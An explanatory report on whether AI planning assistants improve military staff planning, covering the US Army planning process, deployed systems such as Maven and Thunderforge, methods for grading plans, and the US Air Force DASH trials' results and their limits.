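# Do military planning staffs decide better with AI advice, and what does dependence on it cost?

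## What does a planning staff do, and where does AI come in?

A military planning staff is the group of officers who analyse a mission, prepare options and write orders for a commander. No commander working alone can keep track of how much fuel the trucks carry, what the scouts saw an hour ago and how much weight a bridge will take. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the staff as a way of dividing that mental load among sections, such as intelligence and logistics, that each track part of the information and turn it into judgements the commander can use. Each section keeps its part in a running estimate, an assessment it updates as the situation changes.

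Since 2025 the United States and NATO have been giving these staffs AI planning assistants, software that drafts, checks or recommends planning products. It is still unclear whether the staffs decide better with this software, or what happens to them when it is unavailable. Both answers depend on what the staffs' work consists of.

### From the order received to the order published

Armies plan in a fixed sequence of steps. The US Army's version, the military decision-making process, has seven. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, covers each step in its own chapter. Other armies divide the sequence differently but do much the same things. An invented task shows how the process works.

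At 06:00 on Monday, a division orders one of its brigades, which has 4,000 soldiers in three battalions, to seize the bridge at a small river town by 06:00 on Wednesday so that the rest of the division can cross. An enemy battalion holds the town. There is a ford twelve kilometres upstream.

The first step, receipt of mission, is mostly administrative. The staff collects maps and running estimates and sets a timetable. A common rule of thumb is that a headquarters uses one third of the available time for its own planning and leaves two thirds to the units below it, so the brigade staff may use 16 of these 48 hours. It must issue its order by 22:00 on Monday. In the meantime, it sends the battalions a warning order, a short notice that lets them start moving fuel and making their own plans while the brigade is still planning.

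The staff then begins mission analysis, working out tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks from the order. The order states that the bridge must be seized, but the staff has to notice that this also means clearing mines from the approach road. One limit is the division's ban on artillery fire near the town's hospital. The staff assumes that the enemy has not yet wired the bridge with explosives, which scouts should check. The staff briefs all this to the commander, who approves a restated mission and gives guidance. She might say that an intact bridge matters more to her than destroying an enemy battalion, and all later planning would depend on that priority.

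In the third step the staff develops courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. Here the first COA is to send two battalions straight up the main road. The second is to hold the enemy's attention from the front with one battalion while another crosses the ford at night and takes the bridge from the far bank.

Course of action (COA) analysis, the fourth step, is a wargame. Officers talk or play through each option move by move, working out their own action, the enemy's reaction and their response to it. In the first COA, the officer playing the enemy has hours of warning and blows up the bridge. In the second, the staff discovers that the riverbank at the ford is too soft for fuel trucks, so the battalion on the far side would have only the fuel already in its vehicles. The staff adds engineers with portable matting to the plan and records the result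 in a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what and when.

The staff then compares the surviving options against criteria such as speed, expected losses and the chance of an intact bridge, and recommends one. The commander approves a COA, often with changes. She might take the second one, move the crossing an hour earlier and accept that the battalion will go without resupply until dawn. Finally, the staff writes and publishes the operations order, with its maps and annexes.

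The staff produces the analysis, the options, the wargame results and the order, while the commander decides what success means, which option to take and how much risk to run. These roles aren't fully separate, because the commander can't choose a course of action that nobody developed and won't worry about a soft riverbank that nobody reported. Whoever drafts the staff's products therefore has a good deal of influence over the decision, and the same is true of software that drafts them.

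Staffs under pressure also skip or rush steps. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, summarises what US Army observers see when division staffs, one level above a brigade, go through large exercises. A division's plans cell has nine authorised posts and, if they are properly filled, can complete the whole planning process in about two days. In practice it often gets one short daily meeting. Staffs either try to develop and wargame courses of action in the same sitting, which fails because a wargame needs a finished course of action, or go from a rough concept to choosing targets with no wargame at all. Harrell's remedy, better use of existing meetings, doesn't involve AI, but sellers of AI assistants promise to relieve the same shortage of hours and people.

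### Two kinds of assistant

A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When an officer gives it the division's order, the running estimates and the relevant manuals, it writes a draft by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. If the officer asks which COA is best, it produces the recommendation and the reasons in the same way. Current models can work through the fuel arithmetic in writing, and developers can connect them to a route planner or a simulation. Without such a connection, the model can't test the plan against anything outside the text.

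Developers call a language model an agent when it has a role, access to data and permission to take several steps on its own. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College in which two students used several agents to produce running estimates and other mission analysis products. One agent was dedicated to the briefing.

Search and simulation tools instead generate many courses of action, score each one in a simulated battle and keep the best. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to help a battalion position its platoons. Sixteen different platoons can be assigned to 14 possible battle areas in 14<sup>16</sup> ways, about two billion billion, which is far too many to try. The program starts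 with 256 arrangements spread across the range of possibilities and simulates a battle for each. An arrangement scores well if the battalion loses little of its combat strength and the enemy loses a lot. The program then makes new arrangements from existing ones, favouring those that scored well, by moving one platoon or combining parts of two arrangements. It simulates each new arrangement and discards the lowest-scoring one in the set. For ten platoons, about 4,500 simulated battles are enough. Finally, the program groups similar arrangements so that the commander sees a handful of distinct options.

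Such a tool recommends the plan that did best in its simulator, and simulators leave things out. Schubert and colleagues draw casualty figures from US Army outcome tables, ignore terrain and weather, and keep the enemy platoons on fixed routes however the fighting goes. A tool with those settings could rank the night crossing at the ford first without accounting for the soft riverbank.

A newer variant replaces the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the same simulated fight repeatedly and learns to favour the actions that earned it points. In Corbett's *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a prototype from the US Military Academy at West Point, the program gains five points for eliminating an enemy squad and loses five for losing its own, with smaller amounts for single casualties and for moving closer to the enemy. The prototype handles about ten soldiers a side, with no vehicles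 or artillery. Corbett wants an answer within six hours, roughly the planning time a small unit has, and ran the training on a single off-the-shelf desktop computer because a unit in the field may have no link to a larger one.

A language model can misread an order or invent a fact in fluent prose, while a search tool calculates correctly but on a simplified model of the world, so it is natural to combine them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model reads the higher headquarters' plan and helps with the mission analysis, and wargaming models matched to the size of the unit test the options. With any of these approaches, somebody has to prepare the inputs. Richards and Arrington note that in the US Air Force's DASH trials, the vendor of the best-scoring software cleaned the spreadsheets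 and translated the narrative material for it before it was given its planning problem.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

The most widely used system for operations is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence, unit locations and other data in one shared picture and speeds up target selection. About 50,000 people in the US Defense Department used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of the war with Iran, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO's operational headquarters chose the same product for military planning in April 2025, Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO's version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's security board has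 cleared it for use on the classified network in both missions and exercises (NATO, 2026). It accepts any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. In one large exercise this year, NATO used it to automate the script of events and the opposing force's responses, which is work for the people running an exercise more than for the staff taking part.

GenAI.mil is a more general tool. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025) and added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026. The Department of War describes the ChatGPT version as support for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning. An official quoted in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) said that 1.7 million of some three million personnel had used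 the platform by September, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official, and the two are hard to reconcile. The same models are due to arrive on the secret and top-secret networks, where most real war planning happens.

Two other programmes more closely match the steps in the brigade example. The Pentagon launched one of them, Agent Network, in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and put options before commanders "within seconds", but do not select or strike targets on their own. The office in charge, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November,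 intends it for everything from campaign planning to the strike itself.

Thunderforge is the system aimed most directly at planning staffs. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, gave Scale AI a prototype contract to combine its agents with Microsoft's language models and a software platform from the arms maker Anduril (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to get it first. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), both were using it by October 2026, and agents were building in hours simulation scenarios that used to take specialists weeks. *Media Monitor* is a digest of material that promotes a Scale AI booklet, so these claims are the vendor's own account.

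Nearly all the official evidence for these systems is about use and speed. In Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. These effects are large, but they don't show whether the plans were better than those a staff would have made without the software.

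### Three scores

Suppose a panel of experienced officers could grade a staff's planning out of 100. The grade would depend on whether the staff trained with an AI assistant and whether it has one today.

| | Plans with AI | Plans without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with AI** | aided score (A) | denied score (D) |
| **Trained without AI** | a staff new to the tool | unaided score (U) |

The unaided score measures how well a staff plans when it has never relied on an AI assistant. The aided score measures a staff that trained with an assistant and has it working. The denied score measures a staff that trained with an assistant but must plan without it because of jamming, a cyberattack, a broken link, a fault or the supplier withdrawing the service. A short trial that gives the software to officers who trained without it measures a fourth case, and its result can be higher or lower than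 the aided score.

The gain is the aided score minus the unaided score, A − U. The dependence cost is the unaided score minus the denied score, U − D. It measures how much worse a staff performs after losing the AI than if it had never had it.

Suppose staffs without AI score 60 and staffs with it score 75, a gain of 15 points. If staffs that trained with AI still score 60 when they lose it, the dependence cost is zero. If they score 45, the army gains 15 points when AI is available and loses 15 when it isn't, and whether that trade is sensible depends on how often AI is unavailable. A study that compares only staffs with and without AI can't distinguish between these two cases.

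Switching the assistant off in the middle of an exercise does not settle the matter alone either. That measures the fall from A to D, and the fall is the sum of the two quantities:

A − D = (A − U) + (U − D)

If a staff's score drops from 75 to 45 when its AI assistant is removed, the assistant may have added 15 points and dependence on it may have lowered the staff's own score by 15. But if staffs that never had the assistant also score 45, it added all 30 points and the staff lost no skill. Distinguishing between these cases requires a comparison group that never had the assistant.

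There are reasons to expect that staffs who depend on AI will plan worse when they lose it. Planning is a skill, and officers who let software do the mission analysis get less practice at it. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that observers at the US Army's training centres consistently see better results from staffs that practised the process hard beforehand. Staff size may matter as much. Richards and Arrington favour smaller staffs built around AI, but they warn that spare people help a headquarters keep working when its network link is cut. Using AI could also make officers better at planning without it, if working with a good assistant teaches them things they retain.

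A planning staff could realistically lose its AI. Stanley told the same congressional hearing that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the first days of the war.

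## What counts as a better plan?

The three scores depend on a panel of officers being able to grade a staff's planning out of 100, but armed forces have no agreed way of doing this. Carrying out the plan and seeing whether it works is the obvious method, but it is one of the least reliable.

Most plans are never carried out. A staff develops two or three courses of action, the commander picks one, and nobody learns how the others would have gone. The chosen plan then changes. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes planning as an adaptive process that continues after the staff has produced its order, because conditions change and the adversary has a will of its own. By Wednesday morning the brigade at the river may be following a very different plan from the one its staff wrote on Monday. The enemy may also have guessed that the attack from the front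 is a feint and moved its reserve to the ford, defeating a plan that would have worked against a slower opponent.

Luck also affects whether a plan succeeds, so a single outcome is weak evidence of the plan's quality. Suppose the ford plan would succeed in 70 attempts out of 100 and the road plan in 50. If two identical brigades tried one plan each, the ford plan would succeed and the road plan fail only 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5). Both would succeed or both would fail 50% of the time, and the road plan would look better the other 15%. A real brigade attacks once, with one plan, which gives even weaker evidence.

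### Expert ratings

The simplest alternative is to have experienced officers read the plan and give it a mark. They can notice things that nobody thought to list, such as a scheme the enemy will easily predict. But a single mark doesn't show what the officer liked or missed, so researchers often give graders a rubric, a list of things to check.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed rubric for mission analysis. Three of its four authors work at Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass/fail items for grading the resulting briefs. An item is worth 9 points if the analysis fails without it, 5 if it is important and 2 if it is merely useful. A brief loses 5 or 9 points for each listed mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The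 score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available. A brief that earned 300 of 500 points and made two 9-point mistakes would score (300 − 18) / 500, or 0.56.

Such a rubric is especially good at catching omissions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted nearly 32,000 failures by language models, about 60% were plain omissions and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. An officer could easily miss an omission in a fluent brief because there is no wrong sentence to object to. But the rubric gives no credit for a good idea that its writers didn't think of. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis. To show that, experts would have to read whole briefs alongside the packets and judge them overall.

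### Blind grading and agreement between graders

Graders who know that a plan came from an AI may mark it up or down for that reason. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. As an independent check, the researchers used raters who didn't know which model had helped with a piece of work, what its user had been told about the model, or how an automatic grader had scored it.

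Military plans are harder to disguise. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to disguise plans made by staffs and by CADET, a US Army program from the early 2000s that expanded a commander's sketch into a detailed schedule. The researchers took five synchronisation matrices that staffs had drawn up by hand in exercises and used CADET to produce matrices for the same five missions. A retired officer lightly edited the CADET matrices. The researchers then prepared two versions of every matrix, one that looked human, with spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations, and one that looked machine-made. Nine officers each graded four packages on a ten-point scale without knowing whether a staff or CADET had produced them.

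The CADET plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality, but with only 36 gradings and that much scatter, the true difference could have been a point or more in either direction. Their averages imply that the human plans scored 3.9 in their original style and about 5 after tidying, though the content was the same. The gap could be chance, but language models produce tidy drafts by default, so a fair test needs to present both sets of plans in the same style.

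The disguise was also limited because CADET's matrices were larger and more detailed than a human staff's. Some judges strongly disliked them, apparently assuming that officers had wasted time on the detail.

Differences between graders can also hide a real difference between plans. Suppose two officers grade the same two plans:

| | Plan made with AI | Plan made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict grader** | 55 | 45 |
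| **Lenient grader** | 75 | 65 |

The strict officer scores each plan 20 points lower than the lenient officer does, but both score the AI-assisted plan 10 points higher than the other plan. If the strict officer grades only the AI-assisted plan and the lenient officer grades only the other, the scores are 55 and 65, and the better plan appears worse. Having both officers grade both plans solves this problem. Kott and colleagues never gave a judge two packages for the same mission, because a direct comparison might have introduced its own biases, but as a result their scores mixed differences in the judges' strictness with differences in the packages' quality.

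Averaging scores doesn't help when graders want different things. If one officer cares about speed and scores two plans 80 and 40, while another cares about keeping a bridge intact and scores them 40 and 80, both plans average 60 despite being very different. The graders can't rank them until they know the commander's priorities.

Four qualified planners each gave 190 pass/fail verdicts for MA-Bench, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement between graders, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If two graders each pass half the items, a kappa of 0.42 means they agree on 71%, compared with 50% by chance. The four planners split two against two on 26 of the items. Breaking a plan into small questions evidently doesn't remove the disagreement. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that the grades were right, since officers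 from the same school can overlook the same things.

### Viability checks

Armies already have a basic test for courses of action (COAs). Marine Corps University teaches that a COA must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* briefly defines a suitable COA as one that accomplishes the task and its purpose, a feasible COA as one that does so with the available time, space and resources, and an acceptable COA as one that is worth the cost. A complete COA addresses all the tasks, and distinguishable COAs differ from each other.

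Viability, which is close to feasibility, means that a force could carry out the plan with what it has. It is relatively easy to grade because much of it is arithmetic about fuel, distances and hours. The US Air Force's DASH trials, covered in the next section, scored plans this way. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, extends the idea to law. Experts turn legal rules into a rubric, and an automatic grader checks whether each course of action complies with them.

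A viability check sets only a minimum standard, however. Both plans for the bridge might pass, although one would probably destroy it. The check is also limited by what the checkers know, so the ford plan passes until somebody reports that the riverbank is soft.

To choose among viable plans, the commander sets further criteria. In a Marine Corps University training example, these include tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and likely casualties. Staffs often score each option on each criterion and weight the results, so the ranking depends on the weights. Setting the weights correctly is evidently not easy, since in 2016 the U.S. Army had to correct its instructions for weighting criteria in *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

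### Simulations and wargames

A simulation can play the same plan hundreds of times, which largely removes the effect of luck. Deciding what to count is harder. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines the measures used for COA-GPT, an experimental US Army system in which a language model writes COAs and tests them in a version of the video game StarCraft II. A plan gains 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key terrain and loses 10 when a friendly unit dies or retreats. The developers also count losses on each side.

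Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares this with the body counts that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the enemy dead to please their superiors, and the totals didn't show whether the enemy was willing to keep fighting. A COA score based on kills can likewise rank a bloody frontal attack above an encirclement that avoids most of the fighting. It also omits civilian harm and is calculated as if the attacker knew where every unit was. He proposes replacing single scores with confidence estimates and ranges of risk. A tool might report that the ford plan succeeded in 55 to 75% of runs, depending on how quickly the enemy reacted. He also wants exercises in which both sides plan with AI and evaluators assess both who wins and how well officers work with the AI. These proposals would make the uncertainty visible, but the simulator would still miss the soft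 riverbank unless somebody entered it.

In a wargame, human opponents can react in ways that a simulator's designers didn't foresee, but an umpire must decide what each move achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much the umpire's freedom matters by running each of several AI judges twice on 378 scripted moves from a game about a cyber incident, with the dice rolls fixed. Judges that could adjust a rulebook's difficulty for each move reversed 3 to 6% of their outcomes on the second run, while those that set the difficulty themselves reversed 14 to 16%.

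Totals can hide changes in individual rulings. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves changed by only eight. Epstein recommends that evaluators publish the umpiring method, how often a judge rules differently on the same case, and how many rulings support each conclusion. Publishing these details would help readers compare staffs, though an umpire with fixed rules can still be consistently wrong.

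### Number of options and understanding of the plan

Gallitelli notes that a human staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can generate dozens. The number of options is easy to report but also easy to inflate, because moving one platoon a hundred metres technically creates a new option. Variety is a more useful measure. An evaluator could check whether the options use different routes, main efforts or timings. The Swedish tool described earlier groups similar arrangements for this reason.

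More options also create more work. Kott and colleagues estimate that a staff typically spends two to eight hours analysing each COA. Even at two hours each, a dozen options would take 24 hours, but the brigade staff has 16 for the entire process. Unless software does the wargaming too, most of the extra options will get little scrutiny.

A plan also has to be clear to the people who will carry it out and change it. In the US Army's Warfighter Exercise 25-01, planners often used the phrase "set conditions" but disagreed about which conditions they meant, according to the Army's *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning*. An evaluator could test for this by asking the commander and her battalion commanders separately, without notes, what would make them abandon the ford crossing. Matching answers would suggest that they understood the plan the same way, but wouldn't prove that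 it was good.

This measure matters particularly for AI planning assistants. CADET's users had trouble understanding its synchronisation matrices, even though the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but doesn't explain someone else's well. If so, a staff given a better document by software could understand the operation less well than if it had written a worse one itself.

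### When is time saved a gain?

Speed is easiest to measure, but its value depends on who gets the time saved. The one-third rule gave the brigade staff 16 hours, until 22:00 on Monday. If an AI assistant halves that, the order goes out at 14:00, which lets scouts look at the riverbank in daylight and gives the battalions 40 hours instead of 32. If each battalion keeps one third for itself, its companies get about 27 hours instead of 21.

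The lowest-level units have the most to gain from extra planning time. According to the U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, companies and platoons may get only one to two hours to plan after a change of orders, while short of sleep and unsure where the enemy is. One extra hour from the headquarters above could double their planning time.

But if the staff finishes at noon and the commander can't hear the briefing until 20:00, the battalions gain nothing from the faster draft. They also gain little if the order arrives early but contains mistakes they have to find and fix.

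Evaluators should also distinguish person-hours from elapsed time. CADET reduced the work on each plan from about 16 person-hours to 0.4. But the 16 hours were an estimate for four or five officers working together for three or four hours, so the order could go out at most three or four hours sooner. Kott and colleagues also left out the time needed to enter the commander's sketch into the program. The time saved is a much greater gain if the officers spend it wargaming another option than if they spend it on slides.

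### Utility or accuracy?

Some researchers think much of this scoring measures the wrong thing. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues presented this argument in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, as part of the Machine Speed Command and Control project of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their subject was operational-level planning, which turns strategic aims into campaigns and major operations. At that level, they argue, there is no correct way to frame the problem and no correct solution. Plans are only better or worse, and people can tell which only in retrospect. The researchers therefore consider accuracy generally the wrong measure, for AI as much as for human planners. In their view, a commander needs plausible insight and a logically sound, compelling plan, and an AI planning assistant is useful if it stimulates the planners' thinking and improves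 what they produce together.

This argument has some merit, because a wrong suggestion can still lead officers to notice a danger they had missed, and a test that counted it only as an error would undervalue the tool. But if people can recognise a better plan only in retrospect, they can't be sure at the time that the AI has improved the plan. "Compelling" is also a risky standard for software that writes persuasive prose whether or not its content is sound.

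The alternative is to separate the parts of planning that have right answers. Even a campaign plan depends on which ports can take which ships, what the order forbids and which reports are unconfirmed. In one MA-Bench scenario, the packet named seven partner governments in a table, but a language model's brief referred only to "willing regional partners". A planner might find that brief stimulating and still not know which governments to contact. Such omissions are a particular problem for the utility standard because a fact missing from the brief can't stimulate a planner's thinking.

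Scoring sub-tasks also has a limit, because just over a third of MA-Bench's items are judgements that appear in no document. For those, the "right answer" is what the expert authors agreed a competent staff should conclude. It is sensible to score facts, constraints and arithmetic for accuracy, and to use expert comparison and wargames to judge the choice of approach. A lower standard of accuracy is hard to accept for the factual parts of a plan that could send thousands of people into battle, although Turner and colleagues suggest that operational planning may need less accuracy than fields in which mistakes are critical.

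Their own evaluation followed the utility standard. Two former operational-level planners used two prototype assistants built on language models to work through parts of the planning for Operation Husky, the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. One assistant identified groups with an interest in a given issue and described how each might see it. The other proposed "decisive conditions", the changes in the situation that a campaign must bring about to reach its goal. The software that passed requests between the planners and the assistants was unfinished, so members of the research team did the work of the missing parts.

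The first assistant identified groups that the planners hadn't considered, which prompted much discussion of how those groups might react. It took 10 to 15 minutes to respond, so the planners kept working while they waited. They found some of the second assistant's ideas new and useful, but others seemed irrelevant or too closely derived from the campaign's stated goal, and the planners spent extra time working out where these had come from. The team traced the problem to an earlier planning step, which had analysed the crux of the operational problem and its weak points but produced too little data, so the assistant had worked mainly from the goal.

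*Assessing novel C2 socio-technical AI enabled planning concepts*, a paper by Attfield, Leggatt and colleagues from the same project, distinguishes formative evaluation, which looks for ways to improve a design, from summative evaluation, which measures how good it is. In a small formative study, two planners are enough to discover that an assistant can contribute a new idea and why some of its suggestions are poor, but too few to estimate how often either happens.

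Turner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that planners and AI were more effective together than either would have been alone, but they report no scores for the planners alone, the AI alone or the two together. The planners also belonged to the research team, had led an earlier week of planning for the same invasion and had produced some of the data that the assistants used. They could therefore recognise a poor suggestion about Sicily more easily than officers facing an unfamiliar crisis could. Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and propose further tests under time pressure, with a new scenario and planners who haven't seen it.

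## Do AI tools draw up better plans than human planners?

Unlike the Sicily trial, three US Air Force trials in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), have published scores. In the third, the best software tool drafted plans much faster than military professionals did, and its plans were viable about twice as often. But the trial covered only a small part of planning, under conditions that suited the software.

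These trials involved air battle managers, who direct aircraft, sensors and weapons during an operation. They decide in minutes, whereas the brigade staff at the river has 16 hours. Each trial isolated one kind of decision. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first worked through a simulated operation with their usual tools to give the Air Force a baseline. Software teams watched them, then spent two weeks writing programs to help with that kind of decision. The teams tested the programs on similar scenarios and corrected them with the battle managers' advice.

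### DASH-1: what can be done about this?

The first trial, in April 2025, tested software for working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards a given unit or object. Such an action might be striking an enemy missile launcher or sending a tanker to a friendly aircraft low on fuel. Four companies and one Air Force team wrote the software. US and Canadian battle managers played one scenario without it and then a similar one with it.

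The Air Force's account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. These two figures overlap, because responding to more problems also produces more solutions. Per problem, the software generated less than one and a half times as many valid solutions as the humans.

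Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team running the trial, described the software's errors as "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate was the same, the software produced about three times as many wrong answers that someone would have to find.

The battle managers also played the unaided scenario first. By the time they used the software, they had practised this type of problem and explained their work to programmers. Practice could account for some of the seven-fold improvement, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

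### DASH-2: which weapon for which target?

In July 2025, six companies and a military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. The choice can be complicated because a strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

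Major General Robert Claude, a senior officer on the team behind the trials, gave reporters a more cautious account that September. He said the human staff had produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but the software's "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The commander of the squadron that hosts the trials told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force hadn't given the software any weather data, though a human would have thought of the weather anyway.

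Claude's account and the official one can both be true, because the humans made mistakes too. But the software's mistakes may differ in kind. A single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, which suggests that most of the invalid ones had the same cause. Programmers can fix such a fault quickly once they know about it, but until then it can invalidate hundreds of options at once.

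The published speed figures also vary widely. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who succeeded Cannon, spoke of a sixteen-fold improvement. The better-known 400-fold figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), whose reporter calculated it from Claude's numbers. The humans produced three options in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds, and the AI produced ten in eight seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds. This calculation counts only drafting time and treats every option as equally useful.

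### DASH-3: whole courses of action

The third trial, in September 2025, came closest to what a planning staff does. British operators joined the Americans and Canadians, and seven teams again supplied software. The task was to produce complete COAs for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The Air Force then assessed how many COAs were viable and tactically valid.

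In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the human planners typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options passed. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options passed. Ohlund added that his team hadn't seen the software invent any facts.

He was more careful in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately taken the operators "outside of their comfort zone" and given them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The professionals' 48% pass rate suggests how unfamiliar the task was.

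The human planners and the AI tools received the same briefing material, about 20 pages that ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile performance. Under pressure, the humans forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tool didn't. That advantage would matter in a war, which also produces unfamiliar problems and too much to read. However, the drafting time of under a minute doesn't appear to include the work the tool's makers did beforehand to prepare the data. A staff in a crisis would have to do that work itself or do without it.

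The 97% also came from the best of six tools, and the Air Force didn't publish individual scores for the others. Picking the best score exaggerates performance even when the tools are equally good. Suppose all six produced viable options 85% of the time and the Air Force checked 30 options from each. The highest score would then be about 93% on average, by chance alone. This effect can't explain a 49-point lead over the humans, but the same tool would probably score somewhat lower in a second trial, and a typical tool lower still.

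Ohlund said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework, and that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators something to build on.

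The Air Force has since published less. In May 2026 it linked three AI functions in one workflow that identified objects of interest, matched forces to them and generated COAs. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, and completed five or six with the software. Ohlund said the data analysis was not finished. Henley's account of a later trial, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no performance figures, although software measured the runs with and without the new tools in real time.

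### Which results are about people using AI?

Most of the published figures compare the software's output with that of unaided humans, although the battle managers did use the tools in the trials. The phrase "human-machine teaming" in the trials' name suggests a different comparison, between people who had AI and people who didn't.

| Result | Unaided humans | Other side | Who the other side was |
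|---|---|---|---|
| **DASH-1, decision time** | baseline | one seventh of baseline | humans using software |
| **DASH-1, valid solutions** | baseline | three times baseline | software |
| **DASH-2, drafting** | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds | software |
| **DASH-3, viable options** | 48% | 97% | the best software tool |

Only the first row measures how an AI assistant affects people's work, and it measures speed. In DASH-3, a battle manager choosing among the best tool's options might have caught the 3% that failed, or might have changed a good option into a bad one. The 97% figure doesn't show which is more likely. It also doesn't show complementarity, which requires a human-AI team to do better than either the human or the AI alone.

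Even the DASH-1 time isn't a true measure of performance with AI, because the battle managers had trained without it and had known the software for two weeks at most.

### What does checking cost?

A commander can't use a plan until somebody has checked it, so drafting speed overstates the time that software saves. Suppose that each option takes *t* minutes to draft and *c* minutes to check, and that a share *v* of the options is valid. If half the options are valid, a staff examines two on average before it finds a good one, and in general it examines 1/*v*. The mean time to a first valid plan is therefore

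(*t* + *c*) / *v*

In DASH-2, the humans took 5.33 minutes (16 divided by 3) to draft an option, and the software took 0.8 seconds, or 0.013 minutes. If checking an option takes four minutes whoever drafted it, and the same share *v* of options is valid on both sides, the humans need 9.33/*v* minutes per valid option and the software needs 4.01/*v*. The software's lead shrinks from 400-fold to about 2.3-fold because checking accounts for nearly all the time spent on its options.

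Four minutes is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps *v* equal and varies the checking time.

| Time to check one option | Human option, draft and check | AI option, draft and check | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5.33 min | 0.013 min | 400-fold |
| **10 seconds for either** | 5.50 min | 0.18 min | about 30-fold |
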